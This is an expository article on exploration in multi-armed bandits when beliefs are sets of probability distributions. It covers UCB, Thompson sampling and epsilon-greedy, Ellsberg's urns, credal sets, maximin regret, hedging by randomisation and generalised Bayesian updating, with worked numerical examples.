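# Exploration with set-valued beliefs: upper confidence bounds, Thompson sampling and epsilon-exploration under ambiguity

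## Bandits, regret and sets of probability distributions

In a multi-armed bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses from a fixed list of actions with incomplete knowledge of their rewards. The actions are called arms, after the levers of slot machines. In each round, the agent picks one arm and sees its reward, but not the rewards the other arms would have given. It can take the arm that has given the best rewards so far (exploitation), or try one that looks worse but might turn out to be better (exploration).

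Most of the theory assumes that the agent can sum up its beliefs in one estimate per arm, or in one probability distribution over the ways the world might be. But the evidence may be too thin, or the environment too changeable, to favour any particular distribution. Economists call this ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty after Frank Knight, and contrast it with risk, where the agent knows the probabilities. A natural way to represent ambiguity is to let a belief be a set of probability distributions. This causes problems for the well-known exploration rules.

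### The stochastic bandit and regret

A stochastic bandit has K arms, each with a fixed reward distribution that the agent does not know. Each time the agent plays an arm, it receives a reward drawn from that arm's distribution, independently of earlier rounds. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 unless stated otherwise. The number of rounds, T, is the horizon.

The usual measure of performance compares the agent with someone who knew all the distributions from the start. That person would play the arm with the highest mean reward, M, in every round and expect T × M in total. Regret is the shortfall:

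regret = T × M − expected total reward of the agent

Proofs mostly use a second formula for regret. An arm's gap is the difference between M and the arm's mean. Regret is the sum, over all arms, of the gap times the expected number of plays. An agent therefore keeps its regret low by rarely playing arms with large gaps.

Suppose a bandit has two arms that pay either 1 or 0. Arm 1 pays 1 with probability 0.5 and arm 2 with probability 0.6, and the horizon is 10,000 rounds. The best possible expected total is 6,000. An agent that always plays arm 1 has an expected total of 5,000, so its regret is 1,000. An agent that picks an arm by tossing a fair coin each round has a regret of 500.

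Researchers want regret to grow more slowly than T, because the loss per round then shrinks towards zero. If regret grows in proportion to T, the agent keeps making the same mistake at a constant rate. This happens with the most obvious rule, which is to try each arm once and then always play the one with the higher average so far. Arm 2 pays nothing on its first trial with probability 0.4, and arm 1 pays 1 on its first trial with probability 0.5. If both happen, the agent never plays arm 2 again, because arm 2's average stays at 0 while arm 1's stays positive. The lecture slides *Multi-Armed Bandits* give the resulting lower bound on regret, which for these two arms is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.1 × (T − 1), or about 200 over 10,000 rounds and 2,000 over 100,000.

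### Upper confidence bounds

The first repair is to add to each arm's average a margin for what the agent does not yet know. Rules of this kind go by the name of upper confidence bounds, or UCB. Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and Fischer (2002), in *Finite-time Analysis of the Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, analysed a version called UCB1, a simplification of a rule that Cesa-Bianchi, in *The Multi-Armed Bandit Problem*, a set of lecture slides, credits to work by Agrawal from 1995. The agent proceeds as follows:

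1. Play each arm once.
2. In every later round t, compute an index for each arm: its average reward so far plus √(2 ln t / n), where n is the number of times the agent has played that arm.
3. Play the arm with the highest index, and update its average and its count.

The square root is the confidence radius, which shrinks when the agent plays the arm and grows slowly otherwise. Suppose that after 100 rounds the agent has played arm 1 eighty times with an average reward of 0.50 and arm 2 twenty times with an average of 0.45. The radii are about 0.34 and 0.68, so the indices are 0.84 and 1.13, and the agent plays arm 2 despite its lower average. Researchers call this optimism, because the agent acts on the most favourable hypothesis that the data have not ruled out. If the hypothesis is right, the agent has found the best arm; otherwise, each play shrinks the radius that made the arm attractive,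 which limits how often the agent repeats the mistake.

Auer and colleagues made "so many times" precise. When the agent plays an inferior arm with gap Δ, at least one of three things must be true. The best arm's average may have dropped more than one radius below its true mean. The inferior arm's average may have climbed more than one radius above its own. Or the inferior arm's radius may still be larger than Δ/2. For given numbers of plays, each of the two unlucky averages has a probability of at most 1/t⁴, which is so small that together they add only a constant to the count. And the radius drops to Δ/2 once the agent has played the arm about 8 ln T / Δ² times. Multiplying by the gap and adding up gives the theorem:

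regret ≤ 8 ln T × (sum of 1/Δ over the inferior arms) + (1 + π²/3) × (sum of the gaps)

With the two arms above, Δ is 0.1 and the bound at 10,000 rounds is about 737, which is not much below the regret of 1,000 from playing arm 1 in every round. At a million rounds, the bound is about 1,106, while playing arm 1 in every round gives a regret of 100,000.

This bound grows without limit as the gaps shrink, but the regret itself does not, since a barely inferior arm adds little regret per play. To get a bound that holds whatever the gaps are, one can split the arms at some threshold gap. The arms below the threshold together add at most the threshold times T to the regret, and each arm above it adds at most 8 ln T divided by the threshold, plus a constant. Choosing the threshold to balance the two parts gives a regret of order √(KT ln T). Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's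 thesis at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, records a regret bound of 8√(KT ln T) + 3K for a close variant with rewards between −1 and 1. She also records that for every policy and every horizon there is a bandit on which the regret is at least √(KT)/10. So UCB is within a logarithmic factor of the best worst-case rate, without knowing the gaps or having any prior beliefs about the arms.

### Thompson sampling

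A Bayesian agent starts with a prior, which is a probability distribution over hypotheses about the arms. In the ordinary theory each hypothesis is precise, meaning that it gives every arm exactly one distribution over outcomes. After each reward, the agent multiplies the probability of each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis gave to the reward, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule, and the new distribution is called the posterior.

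Thompson sampling, which goes back to the first paper on bandits in 1933, turns the posterior into actions with very little machinery:

1. Draw one hypothesis at random from the current posterior.
2. Play the arm that would be best if that hypothesis were true.
3. Observe the reward and update the posterior.

Suppose the agent knows that arm 1 gives a reward with probability 0.5 and thinks that arm 2 does so with probability either 0.4 or 0.6, each equally likely. In the first round it draws one of the two hypotheses at random, so it plays arm 2 with probability 0.5. The agent learns nothing from arm 1's rewards, because both hypotheses agree about that arm. Each success on arm 2 multiplies the odds in favour of 0.6 by 1.5, and each failure divides them by 1.5. After seven successes and three failures the odds are 1.5⁴, or about 5 to 1, and the agent plays arm 2 with probability 0.84. Exploration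 decreases automatically as the posterior concentrates.

The standard guarantee for Thompson sampling bounds its Bayesian regret, which is regret averaged over the hypotheses, weighted by the prior. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, proved that this regret is at most 14√(KT) for any prior over reward distributions on [0, 1], removing a logarithmic factor from an earlier bound. The rate can't improve in general, since for some priors every algorithm has a Bayesian regret of at least √(KT)/20. The constant 14 is large enough that with two arms and 10,000 rounds the bound is 1,980, more than the agent in the example could lose by being wrong in every round. The square root matters more, because it makes the bound per round shrink as the number of rounds grows, to about 0.02 at a million rounds.

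The proof relies on the fact that, given the history, the true hypothesis and the hypothesis the agent draws both follow the posterior distribution. The agent therefore plays each arm with exactly the posterior probability that the arm is best. So any score computed from the history has the same expected value for the arm played as for the best arm. If the score is an upper confidence bound, the rest of the proof is much like the one for UCB, although the agent never computes a confidence bound.

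The guarantee requires the two distributions to match, which they do only if the agent updates the same prior that weights the regret. With a wrong prior, the bound no longer applies as it stands. But a well-informed prior can greatly reduce regret. Bubeck and Liu studied two arms where the agent knows the best mean and the gap Δ between the means, but not which arm is which. A rule modelled on Thompson sampling then has a regret of at most Δ + 578/Δ, however long the horizon, while UCB1 cannot use that knowledge.

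### Epsilon-greedy

The third rule is the simplest, which is why practitioners use it widely. The agent fixes a small number ε between 0 and 1. In each round, it plays an arm chosen uniformly at random with probability ε, and otherwise plays the arm with the highest average.

A fixed ε keeps the agent from abandoning a good arm after one bad trial, but it causes linear regret of its own. With ε = 0.1 and two arms, the agent picks the inferior arm by chance in at least 5 per cent of rounds, no matter how much it has learned. In the example, this adds 0.005 to the regret per round, or 50 over 10,000 rounds. That is far below the UCB1 bound of 737, so a fixed ε may be sensible over short horizons. But the regret keeps growing at the same rate and overtakes the UCB1 bound at around 195,000 rounds.

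Auer and colleagues showed that regret grows only logarithmically if ε falls in proportion to 1/t. Their schedule is ε = cK/(d²t), capped at 1, where c is a constant and d is a lower bound on the smallest gap. An agent that doesn't know such a bound can't choose d safely. For the two arms above, with d = 0.1 and c = 5, the agent explores at random in all of the first 1,000 rounds. In their simulations, on seven bandits with two or ten arms and 100,000 plays each, a well-tuned schedule nearly always did best. It did worse mainly where many inferior arms had very different means, since random trials pick the bad arms as often as the mediocre ones. Its performance fell quickly when it was poorly tuned. A tuned variant of UCB came close to it in most cases without a parameter search.

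### Ellsberg's urns and credal sets

All of this assumes that the agent could, in principle, state any probability as a single number, even an unfamiliar one. The classic challenge to that assumption is a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. Two urns each hold 100 balls, all red or black. The subject knows that urn I holds 50 of each colour but knows nothing about the mix in urn II. The subject considers four bets, one on each colour from each urn, and each bet pays 100 dollars if it wins.

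People typically value red and black equally within each urn, and they value both bets on urn II below both bets on urn I. No single prior can produce this pattern. If someone gives red from urn II a probability q, the bet on red is worth 100q dollars to them and the bet on black 100(1 − q), so the two values add up to 100. The same is true for urn I. As Kosoy points out in her thesis, that alone rules out valuing both bets on one urn below both bets on the other, even without assuming that the subject treats the colours alike. (Money counts at face value here, with no allowance for aversion to risk.)

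Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, argued that the subjects are not confused. Their choices are deliberate and orderly, and a simple rule can describe them, even though no probabilities fit them. On his account, people act as though bad outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest, but they do not expect the worst.

Credal sets offer a way to write such a belief down. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions, and the agent uses the whole set as its belief. For urn II a distribution is just a probability of red, so a credal set is an interval. Let it be [0.4, 0.6]. The agent values an uncertain reward at its lower expectation, which is the smallest expected value that any distribution in the set gives:

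lower expectation of a reward = minimum, over all distributions P in the set, of the expected reward under P

A 100-dollar bet on red from urn II is worth 40 dollars, because the minimum is at a red probability of 0.4. A bet on black is also worth 40, because its minimum is at the other end of the interval, where red has probability 0.6 and black 0.4. For urn I the interval is the single point 0.5, so both bets are worth 50, which gives the pattern Ellsberg described. The two values for urn II add up to 80 dollars, although both bets together pay 100 for certain, so lower expectations do not add up the way ordinary expectations do. The missing 20 dollars are the width of the interval times the prize.

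The interval comes from the agent, not the urn. Someone who took "nothing at all about the mix" literally would use [0, 1] and value either bet at zero, but people don't behave this way. With an interval around one half, the worst-case rule reproduces the moderate caution in Ellsberg's account, but so would several other rules, such as one that weighs the lowest expected value against the highest. The worst-case rule has the firmest mathematical basis and is clearly useful when someone wants a guarantee.

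Requiring the set of distributions to be closed and convex does not change any lower expectation. Suppose the agent believes that urn II holds either exactly 40 or exactly 60 red balls. The expected value of a bet is linear in the probability of red, so its minimum over the interval from 0.4 to 0.6 is at an endpoint, and adding the probabilities in between leaves every lower expectation unchanged. The same holds for any set of distributions.

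Randomising can also raise the expected reward that an agent with set-valued beliefs is guaranteed. A Bayesian agent never gains in expected reward by tossing a coin between two options, because the better option is at least as good as the mixture. Suppose instead that an agent with the interval [0.4, 0.6] must bet on red or black from urn II. Either bet guarantees an expected 40 dollars. If the agent chooses the colour by tossing a fair coin, it wins with probability one half whatever the urn contains, and the guarantee rises to 50 dollars. This assumes that whoever fills the urn does not see the result of the toss first.

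### From sets of distributions to hypotheses about arms

The two urns make a bandit problem. Arm 1 draws from urn I and pays 1 for red, so its mean is 0.5. Arm 2 draws from urn II and pays 1 for red, but the agent knows only that the probability of red lies in [0.4, 0.6]. The lower expectation of arm 1 is 0.5 and that of arm 2 is 0.4.

An interval like this can enter the agent's beliefs in two ways. In the first, the urn has a fixed mix that the agent doesn't know. Each possible mix is a precise hypothesis, and the ambiguity is about how much weight each deserves. The agent holds a set of prior distributions over these hypotheses, with no prior preferred to the others. Suppose it considers only the mixes 0.4 and 0.6 and lets the prior weight on 0.6 be anything from 0.2 to 0.8. The chance of red on the first draw is then anywhere from 0.44 to 0.56, so the lower expectation of arm 2 is 0.44.

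Or somebody may refill urn II between draws, keeping the number of red balls between 40 and 60, by a method the agent can't predict. Then there is no fixed mix to learn. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (Kosoy, 2025), a journal article with the same title as the thesis, builds the bandit problem on this idea. A set-valued hypothesis gives each arm a credal set instead of a single distribution. In each round, the agent plays an arm, and nature, the name for whatever does the choosing, picks any distribution from that arm's credal set. The choice may depend on the entire history and may be adversarial. If every credal set contains a single distribution, the hypothesis is precise and the problem reduces to the ordinary stochastic bandit.

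Kosoy illustrates this with a controller that sets the durations of traffic lights. In her toy city, the residents of one neighbourhood make a stable expected number of leisure trips, but the split between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films showing and perhaps the lights themselves. The controller can learn the stable total, so the total distinguishes one hypothesis from another, while the split is left to nature and belongs inside the credal set. A set-valued hypothesis can therefore be partly learnable, in that the agent may find out which credal sets are right and still not know what will happen within them.

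### Where the standard rules get stuck

UCB picks the arm with the highest index, so the agent must be able to rank the arms. If the expected reward is 0.5 for arm 1 and lies in [0.4, 0.6] for arm 2, there is no single ranking. Arm 1 ranks first by lower expectation, arm 2 ranks first by upper expectation, and which arm is better depends on the distribution chosen from the set. The confidence radius cannot absorb the interval either, because it measures ignorance that disappears with more plays. If somebody refills urn II between draws, the next draw may still have a 0.4 chance of red even after 10,000 draws with an average of 0.55, so the average does not estimate a fixed chance that the agent can rely on.

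With Thompson sampling, the difficulty arises earlier, when the agent draws a hypothesis. A set of priors leads to a set of posteriors, so the agent has no single distribution to draw from. Thompson sampling plays each arm with the probability that it is best, so if the weight on 0.6 may be anything from 0.2 to 0.8, the agent may play arm 2 with any probability in that range. Drawing a prior at random and then a hypothesis from that prior would remove the ambiguity that the set was meant to express. The random draw requires probabilities for the priors, and averaging the priors with those probabilities gives one ordinary prior.

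An epsilon-greedy agent needs no beliefs for its random trials, because it chooses uniformly among the arms. In the remaining rounds it needs one greedy arm, but different distributions in the set give different arms the highest expected reward. Ranking the arms by lower expectation settles the choice in favour of arm 1. Whether that choice ever changes depends on how the random trials of arm 2 affect the set, and they may not affect it at all if somebody keeps refilling the urn.

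Ordinary regret compares the agent with the arm that has the highest mean, but an arm has no single mean if nature may change its distribution in every round. Kosoy instead uses the best lower expectation that any arm offers under the true hypothesis as the benchmark, which leads to what may be called maximin regret. Whether this benchmark is right depends on whether the agent faces the urn with a fixed mix or the one that somebody refills.

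## Deciding what the set stands for and what counts as regret

An interval such as [0.3, 0.7] for an arm's average reward can stand for a fixed average that the agent doesn't know yet, or for an average that nature may change in every round. Both readings give the same lower expectation for a single bet, but they have different consequences once the agent starts to learn.

### The fixed urn and the changing urn

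Epstein and Schneider (2007), in *Learning Under Ambiguity*, separated the two cases with two thought experiments. Both use an urn with five balls, each black or white. A fair coin decides the colour of one ball. The other four include at least one of each colour, and the agent knows nothing else about them. The chance of black on the first draw is therefore between 0.3 and 0.7.

In one experiment, the agent keeps drawing from the same urn and puts the ball back each time. In the other, the coin ball stays the same, but a new administrator replaces the other four before every draw, without knowing what happened earlier. Before the first draw, the agent has no reason to prefer betting on one urn over the other. After one black draw, Epstein and Schneider expect people to prefer betting on black from the fixed urn, because the draw is better evidence about an urn that stays the same. After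 thousands of draws, the agent can treat the observed share of black balls in the fixed urn as the true one. With the changing urn, the most it can learn is the colour of the coin ball. If that ball is black, the chance of black on the next draw is between 0.4 and 0.8, and more draws won't narrow that range.

These are judgements about what seems reasonable, and Epstein and Schneider did not test them on subjects. But the judgements show that an agent may need both kinds of set at once. Epstein and Schneider's model has a set of priors for the features that stay constant, and a set of likelihoods (probabilities of the observations given those features) for everything the agent doesn't expect to learn.

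To decide between the readings, a designer can ask whether the agent, after averaging 0.7 over 10,000 plays, should count on 0.7 from the next play. If so, the mean is a fixed unknown; otherwise, the variation belongs inside a set-valued hypothesis. Kosoy gives the example of a doctor who adjusts a patient's doses every month. Studies have established how the probabilities of two symptoms depend on the doses, up to some constants that differ between patients. The doctor can learn these constants, so they distinguish one hypothesis from another. A third symptom depends on the patient's history in ways nobody understands well, so its probability is left to nature. Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, make a similar distinction for a household robot, which can learn fixed probabilities for how objects move but only sets of probabilities for what people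 do.

### The running example

From here on, the example has two arms, A and B, which each give a reward of 1 or 0. The agent knows that arm A gives 1 with probability 0.5 in every round, and is unsure only about arm B.

In the fixed-mean reading, B pays 1 with the same probability in every round, either 0.3 or 0.7. The agent has a set of priors over these two precise hypotheses.

In the floor reading, B's probability may change in every round and may depend on everything that has happened so far. The agent considers two set-valued hypotheses:

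- H1: B pays at least 0.3 on average in every round.
- H2: B pays at least 0.7 on average in every round.

H1 allows any probability from 0.3 to 1, and H2 any probability from 0.7 to 1. H2 is contained in H1, so whenever H2 is true, H1 is too. In ordinary Bayesian learning, by contrast, the hypotheses are mutually exclusive. Appel and Kosoy explicitly allow several hypotheses to be true at once, since each describes the environment only in part.

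Suppose the agent plays B a hundred times and it pays 70 times. In the fixed-mean reading, these results favour 0.7 over 0.3 by a factor of (7/3)⁴⁰, or about 500 trillion, so any prior that gave 0.7 a reasonable chance leads to near-certainty that the mean is 0.7. In the floor reading, the same results fit both hypotheses, because under H1 B's chance of paying may be 0.7 for a hundred rounds and 0.3 afterwards. Good results can therefore never establish H2, although a long run of poor results can rule it out.

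### Three benchmarks

In the fixed-mean reading, ordinary regret applies unchanged. If B's mean is 0.7, an agent that always plays A loses 0.2 per round compared with the best arm, or 2,000 over 10,000 rounds. If B's mean is 0.3, it loses nothing.

In the floor reading, there may be no arm that is best in every round. Suppose B pays with probability 0.9 in the first 5,000 rounds and 0.3 in the last 5,000, whatever the agent does. Someone who always knew the better arm would switch from B to A halfway and expect to earn 7,000. No agent can match that in general. In adversarial bandits, where rewards may follow any sequence, researchers therefore usually compare the agent with the best fixed arm in hindsight, the one that would have earned the most if played in every round. Here that arm is B, with an expected total of 6,000.

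The maximin value is an even lower benchmark. In this environment, H1 is true and H2 is false. Under H1, the lower expectation is 0.5 for A and 0.3 for B, so the best guarantee is 0.5 per round, or 5,000 in total. An agent that always plays A therefore meets this benchmark but falls short of the other two by 2,000 and 1,000.

Hindsight may look like a fair compromise, but it can mislead when nature reacts to the agent. Suppose B pays with probability 0.9 in the first round and in any round that follows a play of A, and with probability 0.3 otherwise. An agent that always plays A expects 5,000. In every round B was offering 0.9, so in hindsight B seems to have been worth 9,000. But an agent that always played B would have collected only about 3,000. (Alternating between the arms would have earned 7,000, which neither fixed arm comes near.)

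Kosoy has a more basic objection to the hindsight benchmark. In her setting, nature chooses a distribution only for the arm the agent plays, so the reward the other arm would have given is undefined. In some tasks with many steps, the benchmark can also force regret that is exponential in the length of the task.

### Maximin regret

Kosoy and Pathak (2026) give the newest statement of the set-valued problem in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*. As in Kosoy's version, nature moves second in every round, choosing from the credal set of the arm the agent has just picked. The true hypothesis, which supplies the credal sets, is fixed and unknown to the agent.

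Let V be the maximin value of the true hypothesis, which is the highest lower expectation that any arm has under it. Then

maximin regret = T × V − expected total reward of the agent when nature does its worst

In the running example, V is 0.5 under H1 and 0.7 under H2. Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that always plays A has no regret against H1 but a regret of 2,000 against H2. An agent that always plays B earns at least 7,000 under H2 and has no regret, but under H1 nature can hold it to 3,000, which is 2,000 below the benchmark. To keep its regret low against both hypotheses, the agent has to try B and return to A if B's rewards are too low.

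Kosoy describes the weaker benchmark as a trade-off for making weaker assumptions. Suppose B pays 0.6 in every round. Then H1 is the only true hypothesis, and an agent that always plays A has no maximin regret, although over 10,000 rounds it earns 1,000 less than it would by always playing B.

An agent with low maximin regret against every hypothesis also does well when the environment is better than the worst case. Suppose its regret over 10,000 rounds is at most 400 against H1 and at most 400 against H2, and suppose B actually pays 0.8 in every round. This environment satisfies H2, and the bound for H2 covers every environment that does. The agent therefore earns at least 7,000 − 400 = 6,600, although H1 is also true and guarantees only 5,000. The agent does not have to work out that H2 is true, which no data could show. Appel and Kosoy point out that the average reward of such an agent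 comes close to or exceeds the highest maximin value among the true hypotheses.

How much the agent can exploit a favorable environment therefore depends on which hypotheses it considers. With only H1 and H2, the guarantee is 0.7 per round when B yields 0.8, and 0.5 when B yields 0.6. With a hypothesis for a floor at every multiple of 0.1, the guarantee would be at most 0.1 below a constant mean, apart from the regret. But the agent must then keep its regret low against more hypotheses. Kosoy found in early attempts that hypotheses of this kind, which only put an inequality on the expected reward, often have poor regret bounds. With few arms, the agent can instead use algorithms for adversarial bandits, but their bounds get worse as the number of arms grows.

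### Which arms the decision rules permit

Regret measures performance over a whole run of choices. Separate rules for making a single choice with a credal set determine whether the agent may try B at all. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* (2026) names maximin, maximality and E-admissibility as the main candidates. The Hurwicz rule and minimax regret are useful for comparison.

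Under the fixed-mean reading, if the set of priors includes every possible weight on the two hypotheses, B's expected reward before the first round can be anything from 0.3 to 0.7, while A's is 0.5.

Maximin picks the arm with the highest lower expectation, which is A. The Hurwicz rule scores each arm by α times its lowest expected reward plus (1 − α) times its highest, where α measures the agent's caution. Arm B scores 0.7 − 0.4α, so the agent plays it if α is below 0.5.

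Maximality rejects an arm only if some other arm has a higher expected reward under every distribution in the set. E-admissibility keeps an arm if it is best under at least one distribution. Both rules keep A and B here, since A is better when B's expected reward is 0.3 and B is better when it is 0.7.

Minimax regret looks at how much the agent could lose by choosing the wrong arm. It loses 0.2 by playing A when B's mean is 0.7, and 0.2 by playing B when B's mean is 0.3. If it tosses a fair coin, its expected loss is 0.1 in either case. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) gives a formula for two options, which Manski proved in 2007:

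probability of playing B = largest possible loss from playing A / (largest possible loss from playing A + largest possible loss from playing B)

Under ambiguity both losses are positive, so with two options this rule always randomises.

The table also applies the rules to H1 and H2, taking each on its own as the agent's belief about the next round.

| Rule | B's mean is 0.3 or 0.7 | H1: B pays at least 0.3 | H2: B pays at least 0.7 |
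|---|---|---|---|
| Maximin | A | A | B |
| Hurwicz | B if α is below 0.5 | B if α is below 0.71 | B |
| Maximality | A or B | A or B | B |
| E-admissibility | A or B | A or B | B |
| Minimax regret | B with probability 0.5 | B with probability 0.71 | B |

Only maximin forbids B in the first two columns regardless of how cautious the agent is. Maximality and E-admissibility permit B but give no reason to play it, so an agent could follow either rule and still play A forever. Minimax regret makes the agent play B fairly often, but not to gain information, because the calculation covers only one round and includes no later round in which to use it.

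Low maximin regret against every hypothesis combines two of these rules. The agent assumes the worst case within each hypothesis, as in maximin, and tries to keep its largest regret across hypotheses small, as in minimax regret. The second part gives it a reason to try B, since an agent that never tries B has a regret of 2,000 if H2 is true.

Troffaes (2007), in *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities*, points out that maximality and E-admissibility always agree when there are two options. They can disagree when there are more. In his example, a coin lands heads with a probability between 0.28 and 0.70, and the options include these:

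- a bet that pays 4 on tails and nothing on heads
- a bet that pays 3 on heads and 2 on tails
- a sure payment of 2.35

Maximin picks the sure payment, because the second bet is worth only 2.28 when heads has probability 0.28, and the first can be worth much less. Maximality also permits the sure payment, since neither bet beats it at every probability in the interval. But E-admissibility rejects it, because for every probability of heads at least one of the bets is worth more. An agent that takes the first bet with probability 0.2 and the second with probability 0.8 expects 2.40 whether the coin lands heads or tails, which is more than the sure payment.

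### Randomising as a hedge

In matching pennies, the agent and nature each choose heads or tails. The agent gets 1 if the choices match and 0 if they differ. As a bandit problem, the game has two arms, heads and tails. Each has a lower expectation of 0, because nature can choose the other side.

Now let the agent play heads with probability p while nature plays heads with probability q. The choices match if both are heads or both are tails, so

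expected reward = p × q + (1 − p) × (1 − q)

If p is 0.5, the expected reward is 0.5 for every q. For any other p, it can fall as low as the smaller of p and 1 − p. Choosing the arm with a fair coin therefore guarantees an expected reward of 0.5, while the best guarantee from a single arm is 0.

The best mixture need not be even. *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023) uses a game in which the reward is 2/3 for matching on the first option, 1/3 for matching on the second, and nothing for a mismatch. The agent does best by playing the first option with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3, which guarantees an expected reward of 2/9 whatever nature does. With an even split, nature could always choose the second, less valuable option and limit the agent's expected reward to 1/6.

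This randomising is a hedge rather than exploration, because the agent knows all the payoffs and has nothing to learn, yet would go on randomising for ever. Exploration should fade as the agent learns, whereas hedging continues for as long as nature can exploit a predictable choice. Randomising can also serve as a hedge outside repeated games. *Random Cap* (Jia, 2026) studies how someone who knows only the mean of an agent's private information should delegate a decision to that agent. In its model, setting a random upper limit on the agent's choice does better than any fixed limit, because each fixed limit has its own worst-case distribution.

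In the running example, randomising between A and B doesn't raise the agent's guaranteed expected reward. If the agent plays B with probability p under H1, nature can hold its expected reward to 0.5 − 0.2p, which is highest when p is 0. Randomising raises a guarantee when the choice by nature that hurts one arm helps another, but here making B worse does nothing for A. A maximin agent that believes H1 therefore has no reason to try B except for what it might learn for later rounds.

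Hedging also affects the benchmark. O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, measure regret against the value of the game, which is the most that any mixture can guarantee. In matching pennies this is 0.5, while the best single arm guarantees 0. Ito, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Learning in Games with Bandit Feedback*, show that regret against the best single arm's guarantee is never more than regret against the value of the game, which is never more than regret against the best fixed arm in hindsight.

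The gap can be large. Ito and colleagues studied Tsallis-INF, a randomised algorithm for adversarial bandits, and found that if mixing raises the guarantee, its regret against the best single arm's guarantee stays below a constant, however many rounds the agent plays. For matching pennies, their bound comes to 66. The algorithm's regret in hindsight may still grow like √T, but a single arm guarantees so little here that the gain from mixing makes up for the losses during learning.

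### Whether nature moves before or after the draw

The guarantee of 0.5 in matching pennies holds only if nature cannot see how the coin lands. If it can, it picks the opposite side every time and the agent gets nothing. Nature may still know the coin's probabilities. Zhang (2026), in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*, lets the opponent know the payoffs, the history and even the agent's current mixture, as long as the two players' actions are then drawn independently. The value of the game is still the right benchmark, because the best mixture guarantees that value even if the agent announces the mixture in advance.

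In the protocol of Kosoy and Pathak, nature chooses after the agent has picked an arm. If the agent picks at random, nature can respond to the arm drawn, so the agent is guaranteed only the average of the arms' lower expectations, weighted by the probabilities of playing them. That average can't exceed the largest lower expectation, so no mixture guarantees more than the best single arm, which is why their benchmark uses that arm. A designer who knows that nature can't see the draw can keep the benefit of hedging across arms by treating each mixture as an arm of its own, so that nature responds to the mixture but not to the draw.

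The right order depends on the application. In Kosoy's traffic example, the residents know the light settings before they leave home, so randomizing them gives no protection. In intrusion detection, an application O'Donoghue and colleagues mention, an attacker may know how often the defender checks each part of a network but not which parts the defender will check tonight.

Decision theorists have a related dispute about whether a coin toss removes ambiguity. *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion* recounts Raiffa's 1961 objection that people who dislike ambiguous bets could hedge by randomising their choices. The reply is that hedging depends on when the randomising happens. Akita and Nakamura (2025), in *Randomization and ambiguity perception*, describe someone who knows little about Athens or Beijing and tosses a coin to choose which city's temperature to bet on. However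 the coin lands, the person still holds an ambiguous bet. In their account, randomising hedges only if it happens after the uncertain state is settled, because it then evens out the payoffs across states. Monet and Vergopoulos (2023), in *Ambiguity, Randomization and the Timing of Resolution of Uncertainty*, note that the classic framework for such choices assumes this order. The assumption is harmless for an agent with a single prior, but it rules out some plausible responses to ambiguity.

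The dispute affects how to build an agent that hedges. In the earlier 100-dollar bet on urn II, choosing the colour with a fair coin raised the guarantee from 40 dollars to 50. If the coin selects red and the agent evaluates the bet again, its lower expectation is back at 40 dollars, and it would pay almost 10 dollars to toss the coin once more. The second toss would leave it in the same position. To keep the benefit of the hedge, the agent has to choose its mixture in advance and act on the draw without re-evaluating it.

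## Updating the set as observations arrive

In the fixed-mean reading, an agent that keeps playing arm B should eventually learn that arm's mean. The simplest way to update a set of priors is to apply Bayes' rule to each prior separately and keep all the posteriors. Statisticians call this the generalised Bayes rule. It often works well, but with some sets of priors the agent never learns anything, and the rule can lead an agent to abandon a plan it had good reasons to make.

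### Updating every prior

Suppose the priors give the mean 0.7 a weight anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8, with the rest on 0.3. B's expected reward therefore starts between 0.38 and 0.62. After seven successes and three failures, the odds on 0.7 rise by a factor of (7/3)⁴, or about 30, under every prior. A weight of 0.2 becomes 0.88 and a weight of 0.8 becomes 0.99. B's expected reward is now between 0.65 and 0.70, so even a maximin agent would now prefer B to A.

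If a convex set of priors has finitely many corners, the agent can update the whole set by updating only its corners, because Bayes' rule turns the line segment between two priors into the line segment between their posteriors.

An agent that knows nothing at all about B's mean needs more than two hypotheses. A popular choice is Walley's imprecise Dirichlet model, which for two outcomes uses a set of Beta distributions. Each prior works like a record of s imaginary earlier plays, of which a share t paid. The designer fixes s, and the set contains a prior for every t between 0 and 1. After n real plays with k successes, a prior with share t gives

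expected reward of B = (k + s × t) / (n + s)

The interval therefore runs from k/(n + s) to (k + s)/(n + s), and its width is s/(n + s). With s = 2 and a success rate of about 0.7, it shrinks as follows:

| Plays of B | Successes | Interval for B's expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.33 to 1 |
| 10 | 7 | 0.58 to 0.75 |
| 100 | 70 | 0.686 to 0.706 |
| 1,000 | 700 | 0.699 to 0.701 |

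The width of this interval measures only how much the choice of prior still matters, so the interval is not a confidence interval. After 100 plays the width is 0.02, but the standard error of B's average is about 0.046, so the true mean may well lie outside the interval. The width falls like 1/n and the sampling error like 1/√n, so the width shrinks relative to the error with more plays. An agent that used this width as its confidence radius would explore too little.

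### Priors that never learn

If the weight on 0.7 may be anything from 0 to 1, the set includes a prior with all its weight on 0.3 and another with all its weight on 0.7. No data can change either prior, so the interval for B's expected reward stays at [0.3, 0.7]. Excluding these two priors doesn't help, because for any amount of data, some remaining prior gives 0.7 a weight so small that its posterior weight is still close to 0. The 2021 paper *Higher Order Imprecise Probabilities and Statistical Testing* calls this belief inertia.

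The Dirichlet model also starts with an interval from 0 to 1, but it learns. It is vacuous about the next play but not about everything. For example, the chance that B pays on the next play and fails on the one after can be as high as 0.25 for a fixed mean, but with s = 2 it is at most 1/6 under every prior in the set. Walley called such a state near-ignorance and proposed it as a way to begin with almost no assumptions and still learn.

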